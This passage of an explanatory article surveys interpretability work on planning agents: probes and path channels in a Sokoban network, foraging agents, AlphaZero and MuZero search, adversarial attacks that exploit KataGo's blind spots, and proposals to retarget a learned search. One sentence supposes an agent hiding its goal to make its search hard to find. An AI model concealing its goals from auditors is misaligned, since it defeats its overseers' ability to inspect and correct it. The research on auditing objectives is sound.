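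Better play after a pause suggests planning, but it does not show what the plan is or where the network stores it. Taufeeque and colleagues set a stricter standard. First, a simple model, such as a linear probe, must be able to predict the agent's future actions from its current activations. Second, changing the activations so that the probe predicts a different plan must make the agent follow that plan.

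### Reading and rewriting the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of small facts about individual squares. They trained probes to predict two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

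Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for the square in question, and its 160 weights were too few to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations barely helped, so the network seems to store each fact at the square it concerns.

Drawn as arrows, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted its later behavior steadily better. In some levels, the arrows first formed a blocked route, which the network then replaced with a longer one that worked.

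To test whether the agent follows these routes, they built levels with a short way and a long way to succeed. In one set, the agent had to walk to the part of the board that contained the boxes. In the other, it had to push a box to a target. There were 200 levels of each type, made by reflecting and rotating 25 layouts. The edit added a probe's own weights to the activations at a square,

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k,$$

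where $w_k$ is the vector that the probe uses to recognise the answer $k$. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
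|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can sometimes steer the agent away from it. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing because random vectors hardly ever produced it.

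Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 situations from difficult levels. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raised a probe's output to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector. If $p=(2,0)$, $h=(1,3)$ and $\alpha=10$, the probe's output is initially 2. The edit changes $h$ to $(5,3)$, which raises the output to 10 and leaves the second activation unchanged.

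Editing the predicted box pushes changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any of them worked. Editing the agent's predicted steps worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the second measure.

Bush and colleagues had more success with the agent's steps than with the boxes, which seems to contradict this finding. The difference probably comes from the levels. In their walking levels, the agent had to choose a route with no box in front of it. In ordinary play, the agent's steps mostly follow from where the next box has to go. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network relies on its plan for the agent mainly when the plan for the boxes doesn't determine the agent's steps.

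The probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps in advance. A probe could also read a plan from a memoryless network, but this network rebuilt its plan at every step, and the plan did not improve as the episode went on.

Reading the plan also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. The agent apparently does this to gain computing time. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about 75% of the early ones disappeared when the researchers gave the agent six steps of computation before it acted. An auditor who inferred goals from behaviour alone might conclude that the agent liked walking about or was incompetent.

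### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went back to the network from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, 32 in each layer, and labelled them by hand:

| Group | Channels | What the activations track |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where a box will move in one particular direction |
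| Agent movement | 10 | Where the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. A strong activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on the corresponding square will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to fifty steps ahead. This separation lets the network plan two pushes through the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

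If these channels store the plan, the agent should play badly without their memory. To test this, the researchers set a channel's previous value to zero at each step and let the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel carried nothing over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

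Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of 10,000 situations. Editing the agent-movement channels alone did so in 53.2%, partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and editing both sets together did so in 88.1%. A situation counted as a success if edits could send the agent in any alternative direction. Editing the next-action channels succeeded about 99% of the time, but this result is less informative because those channels lie just before the output, so editing them changes the move without changing any plan.

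### How the network builds a plan

Because each path channel is a map of the board, the researchers could use the network's weights to trace how it builds a plan. The relevant weights form small grids called kernels, which compute a square's new activation from the old activations around it.

In an idealised example, a corridor has a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The complete plan is to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kernels that respond to objects in the picture activate the "box right" channel at both ends of this route, on square 2 because of the box and on square 5 because of the target. Other kernels, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, then copy the activation one square inward from each end, to squares 3 and 4, so the two segments meet and complete the route. Negative activation at the target and beside the box stops the segments from extending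 past them.

Other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the route turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

A route that runs into a wall picks up negative activation there. The same kernels that extended the route then carry the negative activation back along it, erasing the route square by square and leaving room for an alternative. In one 20×20 level, the segment growing from the target went up a dead end, shrank back to the last junction and then took the other branch. When the researchers forced the negative activation at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall. In a larger test of the same edit, the neighbouring part of the route survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

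Two complete routes may remain, but short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the stronger activation grows and the weaker one dies out. When the researchers removed the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Other kernels turn the surviving box route into steps for the agent, which has to stand above a box, for example, to push it down. The next-action channels then pick out the step for the agent's current square.

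This account was good enough to improve the agent. On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 stopped the routes from fading, and the network solved a 40×40 level that it had failed before. As far as one can tell, the edit did not change the agent's goal.

Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. An automatic procedure found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. Because the procedure labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves, the replication supports the account of the plan but provides little evidence about how the networks represent targets.

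### What the plan is for

The path channels represent the agent's future moves but not their purpose, and the network appears to represent the two partly separately. Taufeeque and colleagues tested how well they could predict each channel's activations from the current positions of objects, with and without the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 with the future moves and 0.21 without them. For object channels, it was 0.77 and 0.71. The box-movement channels therefore depend mostly on the agent's future moves, while the object channels depend mostly on the current positions of objects.

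The edits are also evidence that the path channels hold a plan rather than the objective. In the 2024 study, once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad route on the agent, it usually worked out a better one and followed it. Edits tended to fail when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. If the path channels contained the objective, rewriting them should have given the agent a new objective, but the network repaired its plan and went on solving the level.

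The better place to look for the objective is therefore where routes begin, especially at the targets, where the backward segments begin. There is much less evidence about this. In the 2024 study, a probe predicted moderately well which target would receive the next box, but edits along the probe's direction changed the agent's behaviour as intended in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% on the generous count. If the choice of next target simply follows from which routes connect first, the network may never store it. Even a successful edit would have changed only the order in which the agent filled the targets, not whether it tried to fill them.

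The path-channel study also reports an informal observation that ablating a single object channel changed the outcome in 18 of 20 levels. That channel responds to boxes and to the agent's future positions as well as to targets, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of removing target information.

A more direct experiment would edit the object channels to erase the real target and mark an empty floor square as a target, then watch the path channels. If a backward segment grew from the false target and the agent pushed a box to it, the planner would be taking its destination from the object channels. This would test, on a small scale, the proposal to control an agent by swapping the target of its learned search.

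However, a negative result would be hard to interpret. The network receives the picture again at every tick, and some of the kernels that start backward segments detect targets directly from it, so the real target would keep producing a route unless the researcher edited that pathway too. A positive result would face the same objection as the channel 55 edit in the maze agent, that the edit had only changed where the network registers the target.

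Two variations would come closer to the objective. The first is to edit the network's record of which targets have boxes. In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoders found features for targets with and without a box, though individual channels already carried the same information. If an edit marked an empty target as filled and the agent then left it empty, that would be evidence that the agent works to change this record. The second is to edit the weights that connect a target's colour to the start of a backward segment so that they connect another object's colour instead. If the agent then pushed boxes to that object with its planning intact, the edit would have changed what it plans for.

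#### Short routes and a step penalty

The mechanism's objective differs from the reward function in one respect. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels score routes by length. The network usually picks the shorter route because segments grow at a limited speed and a short route connects sooner.

They confirmed this by starting the network with two incomplete routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each lacking two squares. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. The test used a single level with an artificial starting state, but it indicates that the agent favours routes it can complete quickly rather than short routes in general. Ordinary play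 can't distinguish these preferences because the routes the agent can complete quickly in normal levels are nearly always the short ones.

The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and they compare the path activations to a value function. Whether these terms fit depends on how strictly they are defined. The network does develop competing routes and keep the strongest. But in 2024 the team looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. A probe could recover the critic's overall value estimate almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares left on the route.

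The network seems to represent the goal of putting boxes on targets mainly as a rule about where routes start and stop. An auditor who searched it for a score attached to outcomes might therefore find none.

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the memory. The researchers say they are not very useful to the network, and the small effect of ablating all 37 non-path channels supports this for ordinary levels. That test would miss a preference that matters only in unusual levels. The team also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent benefit. Levels that provoke these switches would be sensible first tests for the unlabelled channels.

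### Agents that forage

Sokoban has a known solution, which makes a plan easy to recognise. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied recurrent agents in a task that has none. In ForageWorld, the agent lives on a 96×96 grid but sees only the 9×11 squares around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and every episode takes place in a new arena. The reward at each step is

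$$R=0.1\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathrm{sign}(x_i-5)\right),$$

where the $x_i$ are the agent's levels of health, food, drink and energy. With all four above 5 the agent gets 0.5, and with one of them below 5 it gets 0.3. Nothing in the formula concerns exploration or which patch to visit.

The network's memory is a list of 512 numbers with no map-like layout, so it has no path channels to examine. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict from this list the agent's future distance and direction from its present position after a given number of steps. In a later article, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the decoders predicted the agent's position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they regard as a strong sign of planning.

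This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. Training included an extra objective that rewarded the network for tracking its current position, though not its future one. The decoders were also trained on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the rest. If an agent keeps walking the same routes between the same patches, its current position is enough to predict where it will go, even if it hasn't planned the trip. The evidence would be stronger if changing the decoded destination made the agent go there, as it did in Sokoban.

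Behavioural analysis suggested what goals the agent might have, which neither the decoders nor reward curves alone could show. The researchers divided long paths into segments and found that the agent begins an episode with loops that leave the starting point in new directions and return to it. Later it mostly walks straight from one known patch to another. They then fitted a statistical model to its choices between patches. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently, and in some runs it preferred places where its estimate of its own position was less certain.

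The two accounts differ on which patches the agents preferred. The 2025 paper reports that they preferred patches where they had eaten less often, while the 2026 article reports that they preferred patches that had yielded more food. Both could be true if one measure reflects how depleted a patch is and the other how rich it was, but an auditor would need to check this before recording either preference as the agent's goal.

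These preferences also raise Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a goal from a limitation. The researchers suggest that the agent may favour recent patches because it remembers them more clearly, in which case recency is not part of its objective. Decoding patch locations from the agent's memory could help settle this. If the preference disappears among patches whose locations it remembers equally accurately, the agent is probably just going where it can still find its way.

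## Where the objective sits in a tree-search planner

The Sokoban network learned its own way of extending and comparing routes, which researchers had to reconstruct from its weights. In a tree-search planner, programmers write the search procedure, so anyone with the code can read it. But the numbers that guide the search usually come from a neural network, and a reader can't tell from the code how the network arrives at them.

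### One decision, step by step

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and returns a prior probability for each move and a value that estimates the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree in which nodes are positions and edges are moves. Each edge stores the number of times $N$ that the search has tried the move, the average value $Q$ of the positions reached through it, and the prior $P$.

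The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest selection score at each node until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: ask the network for the position's value and move probabilities or, if the game is over, take the score from the rules.
4. Backup: pass the value back along the path and update $N$ and $Q$ for every move on it, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

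The selection score of a move is

$$Q+\frac{c\,P\sqrt{n}}{1+N},$$

where $n$ is the total number of times the search has tried any of the moves from the same position.

The first term favours moves that have led to good positions. The second favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets this term's weight. After a fixed number of simulations (800 in AlphaZero's training games), the program normally plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest $Q$, because an average based on a few visits can be high by chance.

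Suppose a planner for a war game has two options, X with a prior of 0.8 and Y with a prior of 0.2, and the exploration constant $c$ is 1. After 16 simulations, X has 13 visits and an average value of 0.50, and Y has 3 visits and an average value of 0.55. The selection scores are $0.50+0.8\times4/14\approx0.73$ for X and $0.55+0.2\times4/4=0.75$ for Y, so the next simulation tries Y. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.59, Y's average rises to 0.56.

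A planner that stopped here would play X, which has 13 visits to Y's 4, although Y has the higher average. If the averages stayed at 0.50 for X and 0.55 for Y, Y would need about 570 simulations in total to overtake X in visits.

Self-play turns these searches into training data. For each position, the program records the share of visits that each move received, $\pi$, and, once the game is over, the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network to reduce

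$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value $v$ towards the actual result, and the second moves the priors $p$ towards the visit shares. In the example, the 17 visits would give Y a target of 0.24, slightly above its prior of 0.2. Over many rounds, the policy prior absorbs whatever the evaluator favours.

*Dual Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes the search as a compromise between choosing high-value moves and staying close to the prior. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this compromise improves play only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

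### Where an objective can enter

An objective can enter the planner through five of its parts:

| Part | What an auditor can log | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and final scoring | The code and the score of every finished game in the tree | Whether the designers wanted everything the scoring rewards |
| Leaf evaluator | The value of every position it scores | What the value is made of |
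| Policy prior | The probability and visit count of every move | Why the network gives a move a low probability |
| Learned world model | Predicted rewards and internal states | Which real situation an internal state corresponds to, if any |
| Search settings | The number of simulations, $c$ and any added randomness | Which decisions would change under other settings, until someone tries them |

The scoring rule is the easiest part to check, but small changes to it can alter the planner's choices. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, maximised the probability of winning at Go. AlphaZero maximises the expected result, with a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. If its programmers had scored a draw as −0.5, AlphaZero would prefer the even chance.

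The leaf evaluator used to be just as readable. The 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues compared with AlphaZero, scored quiet positions by adding up hand-designed features such as king safety and pawn structure, each multiplied by a weight that an auditor could look up. AlphaZero's network returns a single number with no such breakdown.

The policy prior can prevent the evaluator from influencing the choice of move. Suppose X's prior is 0.99 and Y's is 0.01, and untried moves start with an average of 0. If X's average stays at 0.50, the search first tries Y after about 2,700 simulations. A planner limited to 800 simulations never evaluates Y, however good the resulting position is.

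A neglected move appears in the log with a low prior and no visits, and an auditor can force the search to try it and see what value it gets. During training, AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the priors at the root of the tree so that neglected moves have a chance of being searched (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026). In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that, with a large enough search, the engine Leela Chess Zero could also recover winning moves that its network had ranked too low.

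A change in search settings can therefore look like a change in preferences. With priors of 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y, the war-game planner plays X after 100 simulations and Y after 800, although its evaluator is the same.

### The same tree from different objectives

The values of 0.50 and 0.55 in the war game could come from an evaluator that penalizes casualties. Suppose X wins with probability 0.70 and loses 40% of the force, while Y wins with probability 0.60 and loses 10%. An evaluator that scores only wins gives 0.70 and 0.60, so the planner picks X. One that also subtracts half the fraction of the force lost gives $0.70-0.5\times0.40=0.50$ and $0.60-0.5\times0.10=0.55$, so the planner picks Y.

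The tree contains the scores but not the win probabilities, the losses or the weight of one half. An evaluator that scored only wins but wrongly put the chances of winning at 0.50 and 0.55 would produce the same tree. A developer reading the log could tell that the planner prefers Y, but not whether it was avoiding casualties or misjudging the battle.

An auditor can test which part of the planner is responsible for choosing move Y over X by replacing the evaluator and keeping everything else fixed. The replacement can be slow and simple. From each leaf, the auditor plays the game to the end many times with a fixed policy and counts the wins. If the planner now picks X, the original evaluator caused the choice of Y. If it still picks Y, the auditor should repeat the test with equal priors and a larger search.

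The auditor can find out why the evaluators' scores differ by varying one factor at a time, which replacing the whole evaluator does not do. If X still wins with probability 0.70 but loses only 20% of the force, the casualty-averse evaluator raises X's score from 0.50 to 0.60. With no losses, the score is 0.70. The score falls by 0.05 for every 10% of the force lost, so the weight on losses is 0.5. The original choice of Y showed only that the weight was above one third, where the two options tie.

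In a real game, casualties are hard to vary without changing the chance of winning, because a smaller force fights worse. Even an evaluator that scored only wins would therefore respond to casualties. The auditor can avoid this problem by using positions in which the battle is nearly over and the planner's side is certain to win. An evaluator that scores only wins should give these positions about 1 whatever the casualties, while the casualty-averse one should give 0.8 if the force has lost 40%. The positions still need to resemble ones from training, or the network's outputs may not be informative.

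Developers can make much of this work unnecessary by training the evaluator to output the chance of winning and the expected losses separately. Backup only averages values, so the search can carry both numbers up the tree and combine them at each selection step without changing any decision. The log would then contain 0.70 and 0.40 for X instead of 0.50. As with reward decomposition, someone would still need to check that each output measures what its name suggests.

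### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the real rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), learns a model to use in place of the rules. One function turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a move. A third predicts the policy and the value from each hidden state. The search uses only these predictions.

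During training, MuZero starts from a recorded position, feeds the agent's moves into the model, and compares its predictions with what happened over five steps. The predicted policy, value, and reward are trained to match the search's visit shares, the later return, and the observed reward, respectively. A hidden state need not match a real position or contain enough information to reconstruct the board. MuZero checks whether moves are legal only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search may consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended, and it depends on what the network has learned to predict in those cases.

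Researchers call a model of this kind value-equivalent, meaning that planning with it gives the right values even if it is wrong about the environment in other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the definition depends on a chosen set of policies and value functions. As that set grows, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left.

So in the war game, a MuZero-style planner trained only on wins would have to keep track of casualties as long as they affected the outcome, but its hidden states could drop them once victory was certain. An auditor might then be unable to recover the predicted number of casualties on a given branch from the model. A linear probe could test whether the hidden states contain this information.

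MuZero's predicted rewards show what it expects to receive for each imagined move, so the auditor doesn't have to recover them from Q-values with the Bellman equation. They are less informative in board games, where the only reward comes at the end. The auditor should also log the raw Q-values, because MuZero rescales $Q$ during selection using the lowest and highest values in the tree, which can make a slight preference look overwhelming. For example, if those values were 0.50 and 0.55, they would become 0 and 1.

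MuZero's learned model seems more reliable in some games than in others. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched a search with a perfect simulator even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari video games, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations, which they think is because the model is less accurate there.

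*What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that MuZero's learned model struggles to evaluate policies other than those that produced its training data. The policy prior hides much of this problem because it keeps the search near moves for which the model is more accurate. An auditor who changes the prior or replaces the evaluator may push the search toward moves for which the model was already unreliable. A strange decision after such an edit could therefore come from the model's errors rather than from the objective.

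### KataGo's blind spots

Errors in an evaluator can produce behaviour that looks like a strange goal. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source Go program with AlphaZero-style training and search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat KataGo. These attackers lose to human amateurs but lead KataGo into disastrous mistakes.

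Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few of the attacker's stones inside KataGo's territory kept that territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them. KataGo therefore behaved as if it were trying to win by human scoring, although its training had rewarded winning by the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against the network without search. It won none of 1,000 games after Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbade KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result.

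The second attack is harder to stop. The attacker lets KataGo surround a group of its stones with a large ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the improved versions and tried further defences, including nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and a defender in turn:

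| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's search (visits per move) | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
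| May 2024, with more such training | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training but not against new versions of them. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer instead of the convolutional network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

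KataGo's evaluator gives losing a low score, but in these games it fails to predict the loss. For most of a lost game, it typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and the prediction often collapses just one move before the capture. These predictions suggest that the losses don't come from a preference for building rings or an indifference to losing them, although someone who saw only the lost games might conclude that they do.

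This is not conclusive, because an evaluator that scored rings highly whether or not they helped to win would also lower its score when one disappeared. A better test would use positions in which KataGo is about to lose a ring but already controls enough of the board to win. A high score there would suggest that the evaluator's score depends on the result and not on the ring.

More search can also help test whether an agent is making a mistake or has rings as its goal. It should reduce mistakes, because it reaches positions closer to the capture, which the evaluator judges correctly. If rings were the goal, more search should make the agent better at getting them. The attacker's win rate against the undefended KataGo fell from 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits to 82% with a million and 72% with ten million, which points to error. The decline is very slow, though, and ten million visits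 take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. An auditor can therefore look at the direction of the change but can't expect the mistake to disappear.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were similar until layer 26, where a few channels differed sharply. Training on ring positions had changed the same channels in a similar way, so the network's assessment of rings probably depends on them. KataGo also predicts which player will own each point on the board, and although it does not use these predictions to choose moves, they provide a further check. If it predicts that it will keep the points under a ring that will be captured, it has assessed the position incorrectly rather than just given the loss too little weight.

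The "gift" attack in the table looks even more like a strange goal. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Tseng and colleagues point out that the exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without this rule, so overlooking the rule can't fully explain the move. The attack also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, which again fits an error better than a preference.

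Retraining is a poor way to tell an error from a preference because it could remove either. Tests on the existing network should come first.

### Retargeting the search

An auditor who finds that a planner has the wrong objective might want to replace the objective and keep the planning ability. John Wentworth proposed this for trained neural networks in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*. As in the study with the blue and purple keys, the idea is that a capable network develops a general search procedure with a replaceable target. Researchers would use interpretability tools to find where the network stores that target and how it represents what they actually want, then replace the target with that representation.

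The proposal assumes that the network contains such a search, that the goal is separable from the rest of it, and that the network already has a usable concept of what the researchers want. The maze and Sokoban networks only partly support these assumptions. Editing channel 55 probably changed only the maze network's representation of where the cheese was, and in the Sokoban network the goal seems to lie mostly in the kernels that start and stop routes.

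Critics object that efficient search relies on shortcuts that suit one goal. If someone retargeted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging which moves lead to a win would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. There are usually far too many possible plans to compare. If a system generates ten plans and picks the best, most of its skill lies in generating those ten, and changing the final criterion may achieve little.

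A defender of the proposal replies that people use the same planning ability for tasks as different as finding housing for a group and organising online events, but concedes that most people act mostly out of habit. Defenders also accept that much of the work would be specifying the new problem, perhaps including its subgoals. One critic doubts that editing an adult's brain in this way would be easy, even with excellent tools.

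Retargeting is also difficult with incomplete tools. A researcher who can identify only some of a network's concepts might still catch a suspicious one, but retargeting requires finding both the search and the right replacement goal. An agent hiding its goal could also make the search hard to find.

AlphaZero-style planners are the most favourable case because the search is ordinary code that takes the evaluator as a separate input. But the old objective remains in the policy prior, which was trained on searches that used the old evaluator. If training on wins alone had reduced Y's prior to 0.01, a search with a new casualty-averse evaluator would never evaluate Y within 800 simulations. A strong prior can also play well by itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero did well at Atari games with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. MuZero's learned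 model may also lack the quantities that a new objective needs.

Researchers could measure how much of the old objective remains by giving a trained planner a new evaluator, leaving its prior unchanged, and counting how many simulations it needs to match a planner trained for the new objective from the start. Repeating this with equal priors would show how much of the extra search was due to the old prior.

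## What the network inside a chess engine computes and what it finally plays

Replacing a planner's evaluator or making its priors uniform can show which part caused a decision, but not how the network computed its outputs. Several groups have studied that computation in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine built like AlphaZero. One network supplies both the priors and the values for Leela's search.

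The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model treats words and parts of words. Each of its 15 layers updates a list of 768 numbers for every square. Within a layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. After the last layer, a policy head scores each move using the numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands, and a value head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same model.

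In earlier research on AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to detect human chess concepts in the network's activations, and Schut and colleagues found new concepts that people could learn.

### Future moves in the activations

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network looks ahead by itself. They switched off the search and used only the policy head, which still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a smaller version did not.

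In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network chooses the knight move because it leads to the rook move, activations on h4 should affect that choice.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that strongly affected the network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's, since such changes are more likely to matter only to a player who looks ahead. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison,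 they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than that of zeroing the head's 4,095 other connections together. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

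The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle, and probes detected a weak trace of the seventh move. The layer-12 head matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in other lines.

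Cruz also studied 609 puzzles that have two lines of about equal strength, each of which the network chose with a probability of roughly one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests the later moves of both lines affect the choice, although Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

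These experiments, like those in Sokoban, found a plan, which is not enough to identify the engine's goal. An engine whose goal is to win and one whose goal is only to give check could represent the same sequence of checks.

### Reading the policy after every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a different method, the logit lens, to find out which move the network would choose if it stopped computing early. They take the activations $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, set the contributions of all later attention and feed-forward parts to zero, and pass the result to the ordinary policy head:

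$$\pi_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{PolicyHead}(N_\ell(h_\ell))\big)$$

Here $N_\ell$ stands for the rescaling steps in the later layers, which the method keeps because the policy head takes rescaled activations as input. The softmax turns the scores of the legal moves into probabilities. Unlike a probe, the method has no trained parameters of its own, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle itself.

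The researchers had these intermediate policies play one another to check that they were meaningful. The table gives their strength in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. It also gives the probability each policy assigns to the winning move in a puzzle where the player can force checkmate in two turns by capturing on f1 with the queen.

| Policy read after | Playing strength (Elo) | Probability of the winning move |
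|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 609 | 45.7% |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 66.5% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 59.3% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 30.6% |
| Final layer | 2268 | 5.8% |

The last two layers make the network a much stronger player in general, but in this puzzle they shift its preference away from the checkmate. Its final top choice, at 37.0%, is to retreat the queen to c8. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles".

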